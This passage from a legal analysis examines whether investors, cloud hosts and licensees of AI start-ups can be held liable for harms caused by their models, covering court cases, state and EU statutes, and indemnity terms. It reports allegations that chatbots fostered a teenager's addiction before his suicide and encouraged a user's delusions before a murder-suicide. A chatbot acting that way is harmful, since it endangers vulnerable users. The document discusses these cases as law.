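Courts set this protection aside, or "pierce the corporate veil", only in extreme cases. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's test in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The shareholder must have dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence. The shareholder must also have used the corporate form for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that misuse must have injured the claimant. Amazon and Google cannot vote in Anthropic's board elections, so a claimant would struggle to show that either investor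 dominates Anthropic. A contractual veto over model releases probably wouldn't change that, because the power to block one kind of decision is far less than domination.

A company that buys another's assets doesn't normally take on the seller's liabilities. Most American courts recognise four exceptions to this rule, known as successor liability, but a deal in which a company only hires staff and takes a non-exclusive licence fits them badly.

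The simplest exception is assumption, where the buyer agrees to take on the seller's liabilities. The published parts of Microsoft's agreement with Inflection contain no such promise. A court can also infer such a promise from conduct, for instance if the licensee starts paying claims against the start-up. A cautious licensee may therefore avoid helping the start-up's injured users.

A court can also find a de facto merger, which is a sale that has all the effects of a merger. Courts look at whether the buyer continues the seller's business with the same managers and staff, whether the seller soon closes, and whether the seller's owners get shares in the buyer. Managers and staff do move in a licensing-and-hiring deal. But Inflection stayed in business, and Microsoft paid it money rather than Microsoft shares. Many courts would reject the claim for the lack of shares alone.

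Mere continuation is narrower still, and covers a buyer that is really the seller under a new name, typically a reorganised company. In *Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman wounded in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 sued several OpenAI companies, claiming that ChatGPT had helped the gunman. One of them, OpenAI Group, was not created until that October, so she describes it in her complaint as the successor to earlier OpenAI companies. Microsoft is plainly not Inflection under a new name. A claimant's lawyer would still cite the CMA's finding that part of Inflection's business continued inside Microsoft, but the CMA was asking whether a business had moved, and a court would ask whether the same company, with the same owners, had carried on.

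The last exception is fraud, where the parties arranged the sale to escape the seller's creditors. A licensee that pays hundreds of millions of dollars for a non-exclusive licence has a good defence, because it paid a substantial price. The start-up's payout to its investors is easier to challenge. Suppose the start-up receives $650 million, pays $640 million to its investors and then loses a $50 million lawsuit. State laws on fraudulent transfers may let the claimant recover the missing $40 million from those investors without piercing the corporate veil. The claimant usually has about four years to sue, and would have to show that the payout left the company with unreasonably little money or that the company meant to avoid paying its creditors.

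California has a further exception for buyers that carry on a product line. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a company bought a ladder maker's factory, name and customer list and went on making the same ladders. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable for an injury caused by a ladder the old company had made, partly because the sale had left the injured man with nobody else to sue. Florida's highest court rejected this exception in 1982. Even in California, the exception would rarely apply to Google or Microsoft, because the start-up still exists and usually still runs the product that caused the harm. The argument for applying it would be stronger if a licensee relaunched the start-up's chatbot as its own while the start-up ran out of money.

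### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The fullest ruling on the liability of a large company behind an AI start-up came in a case about a child's death. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, began using Character.AI's chatbots in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to them within months and withdrew from his family. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent, Alphabet. She later agreed to drop Alphabet from the case.

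Google's links to the product predated the start-up. Garcia's complaint alleged that the founders had developed a chatbot model, LaMDA, while working as engineers at Google. In 2021 they asked Google to release it to the public, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The company still encouraged the two men to keep developing the technology there, but they left that November to found Character Technologies. The complaint suggested that the model behind their app "was invented and initially built at Google".

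In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud services and specialised chips, and received a note convertible into shares. Google rehired both founders and gave up the note in the licensing-and-hiring deal of August 2024. Sewell had died five months earlier, so the licence could not have contributed to his death. Garcia's case against Google had to rest on what the company did before then as the founders' employer and the start-up's supplier.

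Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. At that stage she had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they could support a claim.

Garcia first argued that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Google replied that the app contained no proprietary Google parts. Judge Conway agreed that Google would not be a component supplier just because the app used technology similar to what Google had published, as a drug company is not one when a generic manufacturer copies its label. But the judge allowed the claim because Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed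 intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

Garcia's other main theory was that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing. This required her to allege that Google actually knew of the wrong and substantially assisted it. Careless ignorance or ignoring warning signs was not enough. Conway reasoned that a jury could infer Google knew the app was defective if its safety researchers had studied LaMDA's dangers and the founders had built the app on LaMDA.

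On assistance, the judge compared Google's cloud services with the platforms in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an Islamic State attack because the group had used the same services as everyone else. According to the complaint, Google's services were available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had fitted them to the start-up's needs. By this distinction, a developer that rents a few standard servers is an ordinary customer, while Anthropic's multi-billion-dollar clusters are much closer to what Garcia described. Amazon's promise not to read its customers' data would help it argue that it lacked knowledge, but would not make a dedicated cluster an ordinary service.

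Conway also let the negligence claims proceed, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She didn't separate Google from the other defendants on this point, although Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app. Garcia would probably have needed much more evidence at trial that Google could control the risk. A claim that Google had unjustly profited also survived, but only because Garcia alleged that Google could see Sewell's data. The judge rejected the broader idea that Google owed users something for licensing models trained on their conversations. If other courts agree, a licensee will face little risk of liability under that theory unless it also takes the data.

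The structure of the 2024 deal affected the ruling only on whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders. They lived outside Florida and argued that it did not. Garcia answered that they and the company were really the same, and her complaint accused them of returning to Google in a deal that left behind "a shell of a company". Conway gave her time to gather evidence on this and let the founders raise the objection again later. Conway did not pierce the corporate veil, and Garcia did not ask the court to treat Google as the start-up's successor.

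### After the ruling

The ruling established only that Garcia's theories were legally possible in that court, on the facts she alleged. She had not yet proved that Google had supplied any part of the app or knew it was dangerous, and the ruling doesn't bind other judges. The finding on knowledge was especially open to challenge. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that the judge could not yet consider what Google or the start-up had done about the dangers since 2021. If they had dealt with the problem, or believed they had, Google might have won before trial.

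The ruling still allowed Garcia to demand documents from Google and question its staff under oath. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that she had settled with all the remaining defendants. Families in New York, Colorado and Texas settled four other cases, according to ABC17 News, which found no published terms. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreements as "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case.

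A settlement sets no precedent and does not prove that anyone was at fault. Google may have feared losing, or it may have wanted to avoid a public trial over a child's death. It may also have paid very little of the settlement. Even so, a company with these links to a start-up may have to defend itself for more than a year before it gets out of a case.

### Suits over ChatGPT that name Microsoft

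OpenAI faced about 80 injury and state lawsuits in the United States by mid-October 2026, according to an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). The same post argues that any lawyer looking at those cases and another 29 over copyright would have to consider how an OpenAI bankruptcy might unfold. Bankruptcy still looks remote for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it normally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company without protecting other defendants, so claimants have a reason to name a rich partner early.

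At least one injury suit names Microsoft as a defendant. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent months discussing his delusions with ChatGPT. That December, the bank acting as executor of her estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that his mother was part of a conspiracy against him.

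According to Fortune (2025), the estate accuses Microsoft, which owned part of OpenAI, of itself approving a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". That approval would most likely have come from the Deployment Safety Board that the two companies shared. If so, the estate is suing Microsoft over its role in the one part of the partnership designed to prevent a careless release. The board's existence doesn't prove that Microsoft knew about any shortened tests, and no court appears to have ruled on the claim.

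The estate also sued twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of a teenager who died, similarly lists ten "John Doe Investors". Listing unnamed defendants lets lawyers add named ones later if documents show that they took part in a decision. A venture fund can infer little from this about its chances of losing, but a fund that sent emails urging an early launch has reason to worry.

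Most claimants have left Microsoft out:

- Soelberg's own estate brought a separate federal case against OpenAI companies and Altman. A judge let it proceed in April 2026 alongside the state case, Courthouse News reported.
- The law firm behind the Adams suit also filed *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which names four OpenAI companies and Altman.
- The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the death of a daughter, says that Microsoft powers OpenAI's operations and has a significant financial stake in it, but mentions this only as background.
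- Mall's complaint over the Florida State shooting refers to "outside investments and control by entities such as Microsoft" without suing Microsoft.

These lawyers may have judged that Microsoft's resources did not justify the extra litigation. A claimant who adds Microsoft as a defendant has to prove what it knew and did, as well as the case against OpenAI.

ChatGPT subscribers have sued Microsoft alone, over money rather than injury, in a case Law360 lists as *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. They claim that Microsoft weakened OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the remaining claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A host can therefore be sued over a compute contract even when nobody claims that its machines hurt anyone.

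### What the states have done

The 2026 suits by state attorneys general target OpenAI and, in Florida, its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), filed on 1 June, names five OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants. Florida seeks to hold Altman personally liable because he allegedly directed the conduct. The complaint mentions Microsoft's first investment and SoftBank's condition that OpenAI lift its limits on profit only in its history of the company. Florida treats SoftBank's condition as evidence of OpenAI's motives, not as a wrong by SoftBank.

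Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October, all against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No investor or cloud provider appears to be a defendant in any of these cases.

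The choice of claims partly explains this. OpenAI made the statements about ChatGPT's safety, and an investor that stayed silent did not deceive anyone. Public nuisance is a more flexible claim, and states have used it against companies that contributed to a harm without making the product.

States have sued a strategic investor before. In December 2018 Altria, a tobacco company, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul, an e-cigarette maker. Altria's shares carried no votes at first, but it helped Juul distribute its products. Minnesota took both companies to trial over sales to young people, and they settled in 2023 for $60.5 million. That year Altria also agreed to pay $235 million to settle thousands of other claims. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also help sell their partners' products, so a lack of votes would not necessarily protect them if a state could show that they knew those products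 were harmful.

### The risk of asking questions

Garcia's lawyers used Google's caution in 2021 against it, citing its safety research as evidence of what the company knew. A company that had done no research would have been harder to accuse of aiding and abetting. Microsoft is in a similar position in the Adams case, because an investor with no role in safety reviews could not have approved a bad review.

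Courts treated two equal shareholders differently in litigation over breast implants. Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of Dow Corning, which made silicone implants and went bankrupt in 1995 because of lawsuits. Claimants then sought compensation from its owners. Dow Chemical had researched the safety of silicones for the company, but claimants could not tie comparable work to Corning. A federal judge dismissed the claims against Corning but let those against Dow Chemical go ahead. In 1998 the Nevada Supreme Court upheld an award of about $4 million against Dow Chemical for careless testing, although it rejected the claims of fraud and of aiding and abetting. A federal appeals court had ruled for Dow Chemical a year earlier in a case about jaw implants, so testing does not always make an owner liable.

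The Nevada court relied on the law of negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on a service needed to protect other people must perform it with reasonable care. They can be liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the danger, if they took over a duty the company owed to the victims, or if someone relied on them. An investor that ran its own tests for biological misuse and missed something obvious could be in Dow Chemical's position.

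The drafted covenant carries less of this risk because the investor only receives a report, and courts generally distinguish a right to inspect from a promise to inspect. The evaluator takes on more risk because it performs a safety service, and it would want insurance or an indemnity before agreeing to the work. The investor should also be careful about what it says in public, and if it advertises a safety board, it should make sure that the board meets. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue a mining company's British parent over pollution. The parent had published material claiming responsibility for environmental standards at its subsidiaries, and the court thought that a parent might owe a duty if it claimed to supervise its subsidiaries and then did not.

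An alarming report would create a more serious problem for the investor under the law on aiding and abetting. Suppose the evaluator warns that a model can shut down hospital computers. The investor reads this, waives the covenant and pays the next $1 billion instalment, and the developer releases the model. The investor would then have known of the danger and helped the developer anyway, which would leave it in a much worse legal position than if it had invested years earlier and heard nothing. This risk discourages an investor from asking for a report, but gives it a strong reason to enforce the covenant once an alarming one arrives.

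### What lenders learned from toxic waste

In *A. Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), the Minnesota Supreme Court held Cargill, a grain company, liable for about $2 million that a grain dealer owed to farmers. Cargill had financed the dealer, bought most of its grain, and supervised and advised it so closely that the court treated the dealer as Cargill's agent. No single right decided the case, and most lenders have some of the rights Cargill had. A strategic investor that has a cloud contract, consultation rights and control of funding comes somewhat closer to Cargill's position if it also gets a veto over releases, though the developers discussed here are much more independent than that dealer was.

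In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court said a lender could have to pay to clean up toxic waste at a borrower's site if it was involved enough to influence how the borrower dealt with the waste. The judges expected this to make lenders investigate borrowers more carefully. Banks said it would make them avoid lending to these borrowers or avoid asking about their waste. In a survey by the American Bankers Association, most of the community banks that replied said they had turned down loans for fear of environmental liability. The association was lobbying to change the law, so its figures deserve some caution.

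Congress settled the matter in 1996 by allowing lenders to put environmental conditions in a loan, inspect the site, and enforce the conditions without becoming liable for the clean-up. A lender loses that protection if it actually takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs the business, but not if it merely has an unused power to influence the borrower. This is nearly the rule that a safety covenant needs, but it covers only lenders with security over property, and only clean-up costs, and an investor in an AI developer has no comparable protection.

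### When ignorance is no defence

An investor that refuses to look into a developer's risks can be liable in negligence for what it should have known, but only if it had a duty to take care. In Garcia's case the judge noted that a defendant must be in a position to control the risk. A pension fund that owns 2% of a developer and has no special rights lacks that control, so its ignorance may be unwise but is not negligent.

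The reply works better against hosts. A cloud company that supplies a dedicated cluster and can switch it off has some control whether or not it asks about safety. If a court decided that this control created a duty, it might treat the company's failure to request an evaluation as the breach, and having a report would then be safer. No court has imposed such a duty on a company that only rents out machines, and Google's alleged role in Garcia's case included much more than renting them.

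Deliberate ignorance can also expose an investor to liability where a claim requires actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact because it had believed the fact was probably true and had taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An investor that tells a developer to stop sending it incident reports might meet that test, but one that never asked for reports probably would not. Lawyers can therefore still advise a fund, before it signs, not to ask for reports, and that advice is hard to fault from the fund's point of view.

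Better drafting can reduce the investor's risk of liability but not remove it. The parties can assign the testing to an independent evaluator and state in the contract that the investor has not promised to check the results. The contract can't take away outsiders' right to sue, because they did not sign it, but it would be useful evidence of what the investor had agreed to do. Giving the investor only a certificate that the report was delivered would keep it from learning about dangers, and would also help under competition law, but somebody able to act must still receive the full report.

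### Proposals to make investors pay

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), by Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, is the best-known general proposal for making shareholders liable for harm their company causes. If a company could not pay the people it had injured, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to its stake. Hansmann and Kraakman argued that lenders and suppliers can protect themselves by contract, but a stranger injured by a company never had the chance to negotiate.

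This rule would matter for an AI developer only if the harm exceeded what the company could pay. The developer in the hospital example is worth $40 billion and could cover a $500 million loss. If a model instead caused $60 billion of harm and the developer could pay only $20 billion, an investor with a 2% stake would lose that stake and owe $800 million, which is 2% of the unpaid $40 billion. If a fund considering a $200 million investment put the chance of this at 1%, its expected cost would be $8 million, or 4% of the investment. The fund might then demand an evaluation but still invest. At 10%, the expected cost would be $80 million, and the fund might well refuse to invest.

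Opponents fear that refusal. They argue that fewer people would fund AI companies, and that those who did would demand such high returns that useful products would never appear. Small developers would probably suffer most, since they find it harder to raise money than Anthropic does. Supporters can answer that if counting the harm to others makes an investment unattractive, society may be right not to want it. The disagreement is largely about whether investors and courts could estimate the danger well enough. There is little history from which to price the risk of a rare disaster, and if they overestimated it, good projects would lose their funding.

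Pat Akey and Ian Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that gave American parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions at the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they spent less on controlling pollution. Protecting owners therefore seems to have made the subsidiaries less careful. But most investors in AI developers, unlike those parent companies, do not control the developer, so the finding may not apply to them.

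California made shareholders liable for their share of a company's debts until 1931. Mark Weinstein found no clear rise in the share prices of Californian companies when the state ended the rule. This counts against the idea that such liability makes investment impossible, although those companies were not building anything that could cause a nationwide catastrophe.

Collecting damages from shareholders would be difficult. Joseph Grundfest objected that, under Hansmann and Kraakman's plan, shares would move to investors whom American courts could not easily reach. Suing thousands of small shareholders in a listed company would also cost more than it recovered. A narrower rule could cover only strategic investors with large stakes, such as Amazon and Google in Anthropic. They are easy to find, can pay, and already have ways to influence the developer. But if the rule used a fixed threshold,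 investors would have an incentive to keep their stakes just below it.

The same law could remove the incentive to stay ignorant by adapting the rule for lenders. A strategic investor would share liability for harm that the developer could not pay for, unless the investor had required an outside evaluation and prompt notice of serious incidents. Investors that asked for these terms would face less legal risk than those that did not, the reverse of the present position. Some would ask for the cheapest evaluation that qualified, so a regulator would have to set a minimum standard. An investor should also lose the protection if it waives a breach. Otherwise it could require these terms for legal cover and then excuse the developer whenever a launch was profitable.

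## Who holds the legal duty and who bears the cost

Safety statutes place duties on a particular company, usually the one that trained the model or sells it. Two companies can't transfer those duties by agreement, but how they structure a deal can affect which of them fits the statute's definition. They have much more freedom to decide who pays in the end.

### Whoever trained the model

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The act's penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply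 only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

The $500 million threshold includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A start-up with $50 million in revenue is not a large developer by itself, but it becomes one if a company with $10 billion in revenue takes control of it. The framework duty and the penalties then apply to the start-up rather than to its new owner.

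New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties after a first violation can reach $3 million, which is about 25 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

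The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has one rule on transferring a model. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years, or sooner if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". This keeps the state's records up to date but does not make the new owner a developer. A company that buys a finished model outright has not trained it, so neither state's definition clearly covers the buyer unless it trains the model further.

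The EU's AI Act puts more weight on who brings a model to market. A "provider" is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the heavier duties depend on computing power and assessments of capability, not just on how customers use the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a provider with revenue of $33 billion, the maximum fine is about $1 billion.

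A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier could use up to 10²⁵ before taking on a provider's duties. The test is easy to apply but misses some dangerous changes, such as removing a model's safeguards with little computing power.

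### The investor, the reseller and the hired team

None of these laws treats a minority investor as the responsible company, because it doesn't train or sell the model. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reads California's "affiliates" as "potentially including major investors". An investor would need control of the developer to count, and SB 53 doesn't define control. Amazon's 14.6% non-voting stake in Anthropic seems well short of it. The question hardly matters for Anthropic, which takes about three days to earn the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". It could matter for a small developer with a rich backer, because a backer with enough vetoes might count as an affiliate, and its revenue could then make the start-up a large developer. The public would gain from the stricter duties, but the backer's lawyers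 would have another reason to advise against asking for vetoes.

New York will at least learn who some of the investors are. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic would have had to name Amazon and Google if it had stayed private until January, but now it doesn't have to name either. OpenAI will have to name Microsoft if OpenAI is still private when it files and Microsoft still owns at least 5%.

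California and New York require developers to report incidents involving their own frontier models. Amazon sells access to Claude but did not train it, so this duty does not require Amazon to report incidents involving Claude. A reseller may still notice an incident first, because it holds logs that the developer can't see. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer has enough facts to believe that one has occurred. If Amazon saw the evidence and never passed it on, neither period would begin. The two companies could close this gap by requiring the reseller to forward such evidence within a day.

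New York's governor accepted a related limit when she first approved the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she and the legislature agreed that a developer could describe the limits of what it knew when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. The final act also lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, which is easier to argue when a deal divides monitoring between two companies.

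In the EU, a company that resells Claude under the Claude name is not its provider. If the company builds a chatbot on Claude and sells it under its own brand, it becomes the chatbot's provider, while Anthropic remains the provider of the underlying model.

The most awkward case is a licensee that has hired the original team. The start-up trained the model, so it remains the frontier developer after its engineers leave. It must report incidents with its remaining staff, and California's penalties don't apply to it if its revenue is below $500 million. The licensee has the people who would recognise an incident, but it has no duty under either state's act to report one if it runs the model unchanged.

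Further training by the licensee makes it less clear who holds the duty. Suppose the start-up used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁶, and the licensee adds 2 × 10²⁵. California counts the original training run together with later modifications. The total is then 1.1 × 10²⁶, which suggests that the licensee has made a frontier model. But the definition of a developer also refers to computing power that the "person has used", and the licensee itself used only a fifth of the threshold. No court is known to have settled this. The licence could avoid the problem by requiring the licensee to report incidents as if it were the developer, though only the start-up could enforce that promise unless the contract named someone else.

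New York's transfer rule probably wouldn't cover these deals either, because a non-exclusive licence doesn't change ownership. A large developer must also refile its statement, which names three contact people, after a material change to it. If all three left for the licensee, the developer would presumably have to tell the state, but the state would learn only whom to contact.

Under EU law, whether a licensee holds the provider's legal duties depends on what it does with the model. If it retrains the model with more than a third of the original computing power and sells the result, it is normally the provider of the new version. If it only puts its own name on the old model, it is less certain to be the provider, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed.

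SB 53 overrides one kind of private agreement. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops staff responsible for critical safety risks from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A start-up therefore couldn't promise a licensee that its safety staff would keep such a danger from the authorities.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

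Both state laws preserve injured people's existing rights but give them no new right to sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps them more. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

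The directive covers makers of both components and finished products. If a company builds a medical device around a licensed model and a defect in the model makes the device dangerous, an injured patient can sue both the device maker and the model's developer. Each can be liable for the full amount. The two companies can divide the compensation between themselves, but no contract can limit what the patient may claim.

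Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, also becomes a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way and make it more dangerous. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect. This is easier to prove for a car with new brakes than for a neural network, because further training can change weights throughout the model. A licensee that retrained a start-up's chatbot would find it hard to show which behaviour it had not changed.

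The directive's list of liable companies does not include investors. A reseller might be liable, particularly if the developer is outside the EU and the reseller counts as the importer. A distributor can also be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company within a month of being asked. A cloud host could count as a component maker if the product can't work without its service, but the defect would have to be in the hosting, and correctly running another company's defective model probably wouldn't make the host liable.

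The directive would do little for the hospitals in the earlier example. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A patient hurt during the attack might have a claim, but the hospitals would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law to recover their $500 million. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

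### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made several liability proposals, but none is law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee that month. The bill would treat AI systems as products. According to the copy on congress.wiki, a claimant alleging a defective design would normally have to prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue, and that the bill would make some restrictive contract clauses unenforceable.

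Two newer drafts focus on people outside the contract. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, including over harm that AI agents cause. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. They also note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties and says states would be free to adopt stronger rules, but doesn't mention private lawsuits. The third-party liability provision may be harder to keep than the rest as the draft moves through committees.

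Other legislators would reduce the states' role or the developers' liability. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The state Senate sent the bill back to committee in May 2026. If such a law protected only developers, injured people would have more reason to sue the developer's investors, hosts and licensees.

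The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from technology, has written model bills that take the opposite approach. One would make a developer that releases its model's weights strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from later versions. It would exempt infrastructure providers, which would presumably protect a cloud company that only rents out machines. The companion bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, so the original start-up would probably remain responsible after a licensee's routine fine-tuning.

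### How contracts move the bill

An indemnity is one company's promise to cover specified losses of another. A licensee might indemnify a start-up against claims over the licensed model, or the start-up might indemnify the licensee. The company giving the indemnity often agrees to pay for the other's lawyers and, in return, gets the right to control the defence. It may refuse to pay if the other company settles without its consent.

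Most indemnities in public AI contracts are about copyright. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer to defend business customers against some claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. These indemnities would not protect a customer whose use of the model led to a patient's death. Business customers also commonly agree to cover claims arising from their own misuse of the service.

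A liability cap in AWS's standard agreement limits what a customer can recover to the amount it paid for the relevant service in the previous 12 months. A start-up that had paid $1 million could recover no more than that, however large its loss. Anthropic has promised Amazon an average of $11 billion a year, so the same formula could make its cap thousands of times higher. Its negotiated contract may well use a different formula, though.

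Many contracts exclude whole categories of loss, such as lost profits, and an indemnity may end once the customer modifies the model. Courts often refuse to enforce a cap or exclusion that would protect a company from liability for its own deliberate wrongdoing.

None of these terms takes away an injured person's claim or a regulator's power. If a developer fails to report an incident, California can seek the penalty from the developer even if a partner has promised to pay it. The developer can then ask the partner for the money, although a court may decline to enforce a promise to cover a fine.

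### A $100 million judgment

Suppose a start-up has licensed its model to a large company and lost most of its team. The start-up's chatbot then injures a group of users, who win a $100 million judgment. The start-up has $30 million in assets and no insurance. The large company has agreed to indemnify the start-up for such claims, up to $20 million.

If the start-up is the only defendant, it can pay $30 million from its own assets and $20 million from the licensee's indemnity. The victims recover $50 million, half of what the court awarded, and the start-up has nothing left. If the start-up had instead indemnified the licensee, the victims would have recovered only $30 million.

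Suppose the court also holds the licensee liable, and assigns 60% of the fault to the start-up and 40% to the licensee. With joint liability, the victims can collect the whole $100 million from either company. They would probably collect it from the licensee, which could then recover at most $30 million from the start-up. Some states limit joint liability. Florida has mostly abolished it, and in many cases California keeps it for losses such as medical bills but not for pain and suffering. Where each company owes only its own share, the licensee pays its $40 million plus the $20 million indemnity.

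| Who is liable | Start-up pays | Licensee pays | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up alone, no indemnity | $30 million | Nothing | $30 million |
| Start-up alone, with indemnity | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Both, jointly | $30 million | $70 million | $100 million |
| Both, each for its own share, with indemnity | $30 million | $60 million | $90 million |

With joint liability, the indemnity makes no difference to anyone, because the start-up has only $30 million and its share would be $60 million without the indemnity and $40 million with it. If the start-up had $200 million, the indemnity would move $20 million of the cost to the licensee, and the victims would still receive the full amount. Victims therefore benefit far more from a second solvent defendant than from an indemnity between the companies.

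The Future of Life Institute's model bills aim to protect small businesses from bearing a much larger company's liability by voiding contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. But if the rule also voided this licensee's promise, victims who sue only the start-up would lose $20 million. An exception for indemnities from companies much larger than the developer would avoid that.

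The victims might recover less than the table shows. If the $20 million cap includes legal fees and those fees come to $5 million, $15 million is left for the judgment. A lender with security over the start-up's chips would be paid first from their sale, and the victims would share what remained with the other creditors.

Insurance would help more than a small increase in the indemnity. If the start-up had carried $50 million of cover that applied to this claim, victims who sued only the start-up would have recovered everything. An investor or licensee could require such a policy in the deal and ask for a certificate each year, which is easier to check than a promise to be careful. It should also read the exclusions, because insurers have begun to add exclusions for generative AI to ordinary business policies, and a start-up may have a certificate but no cover for the harm that matters.

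### Losses too large to insure

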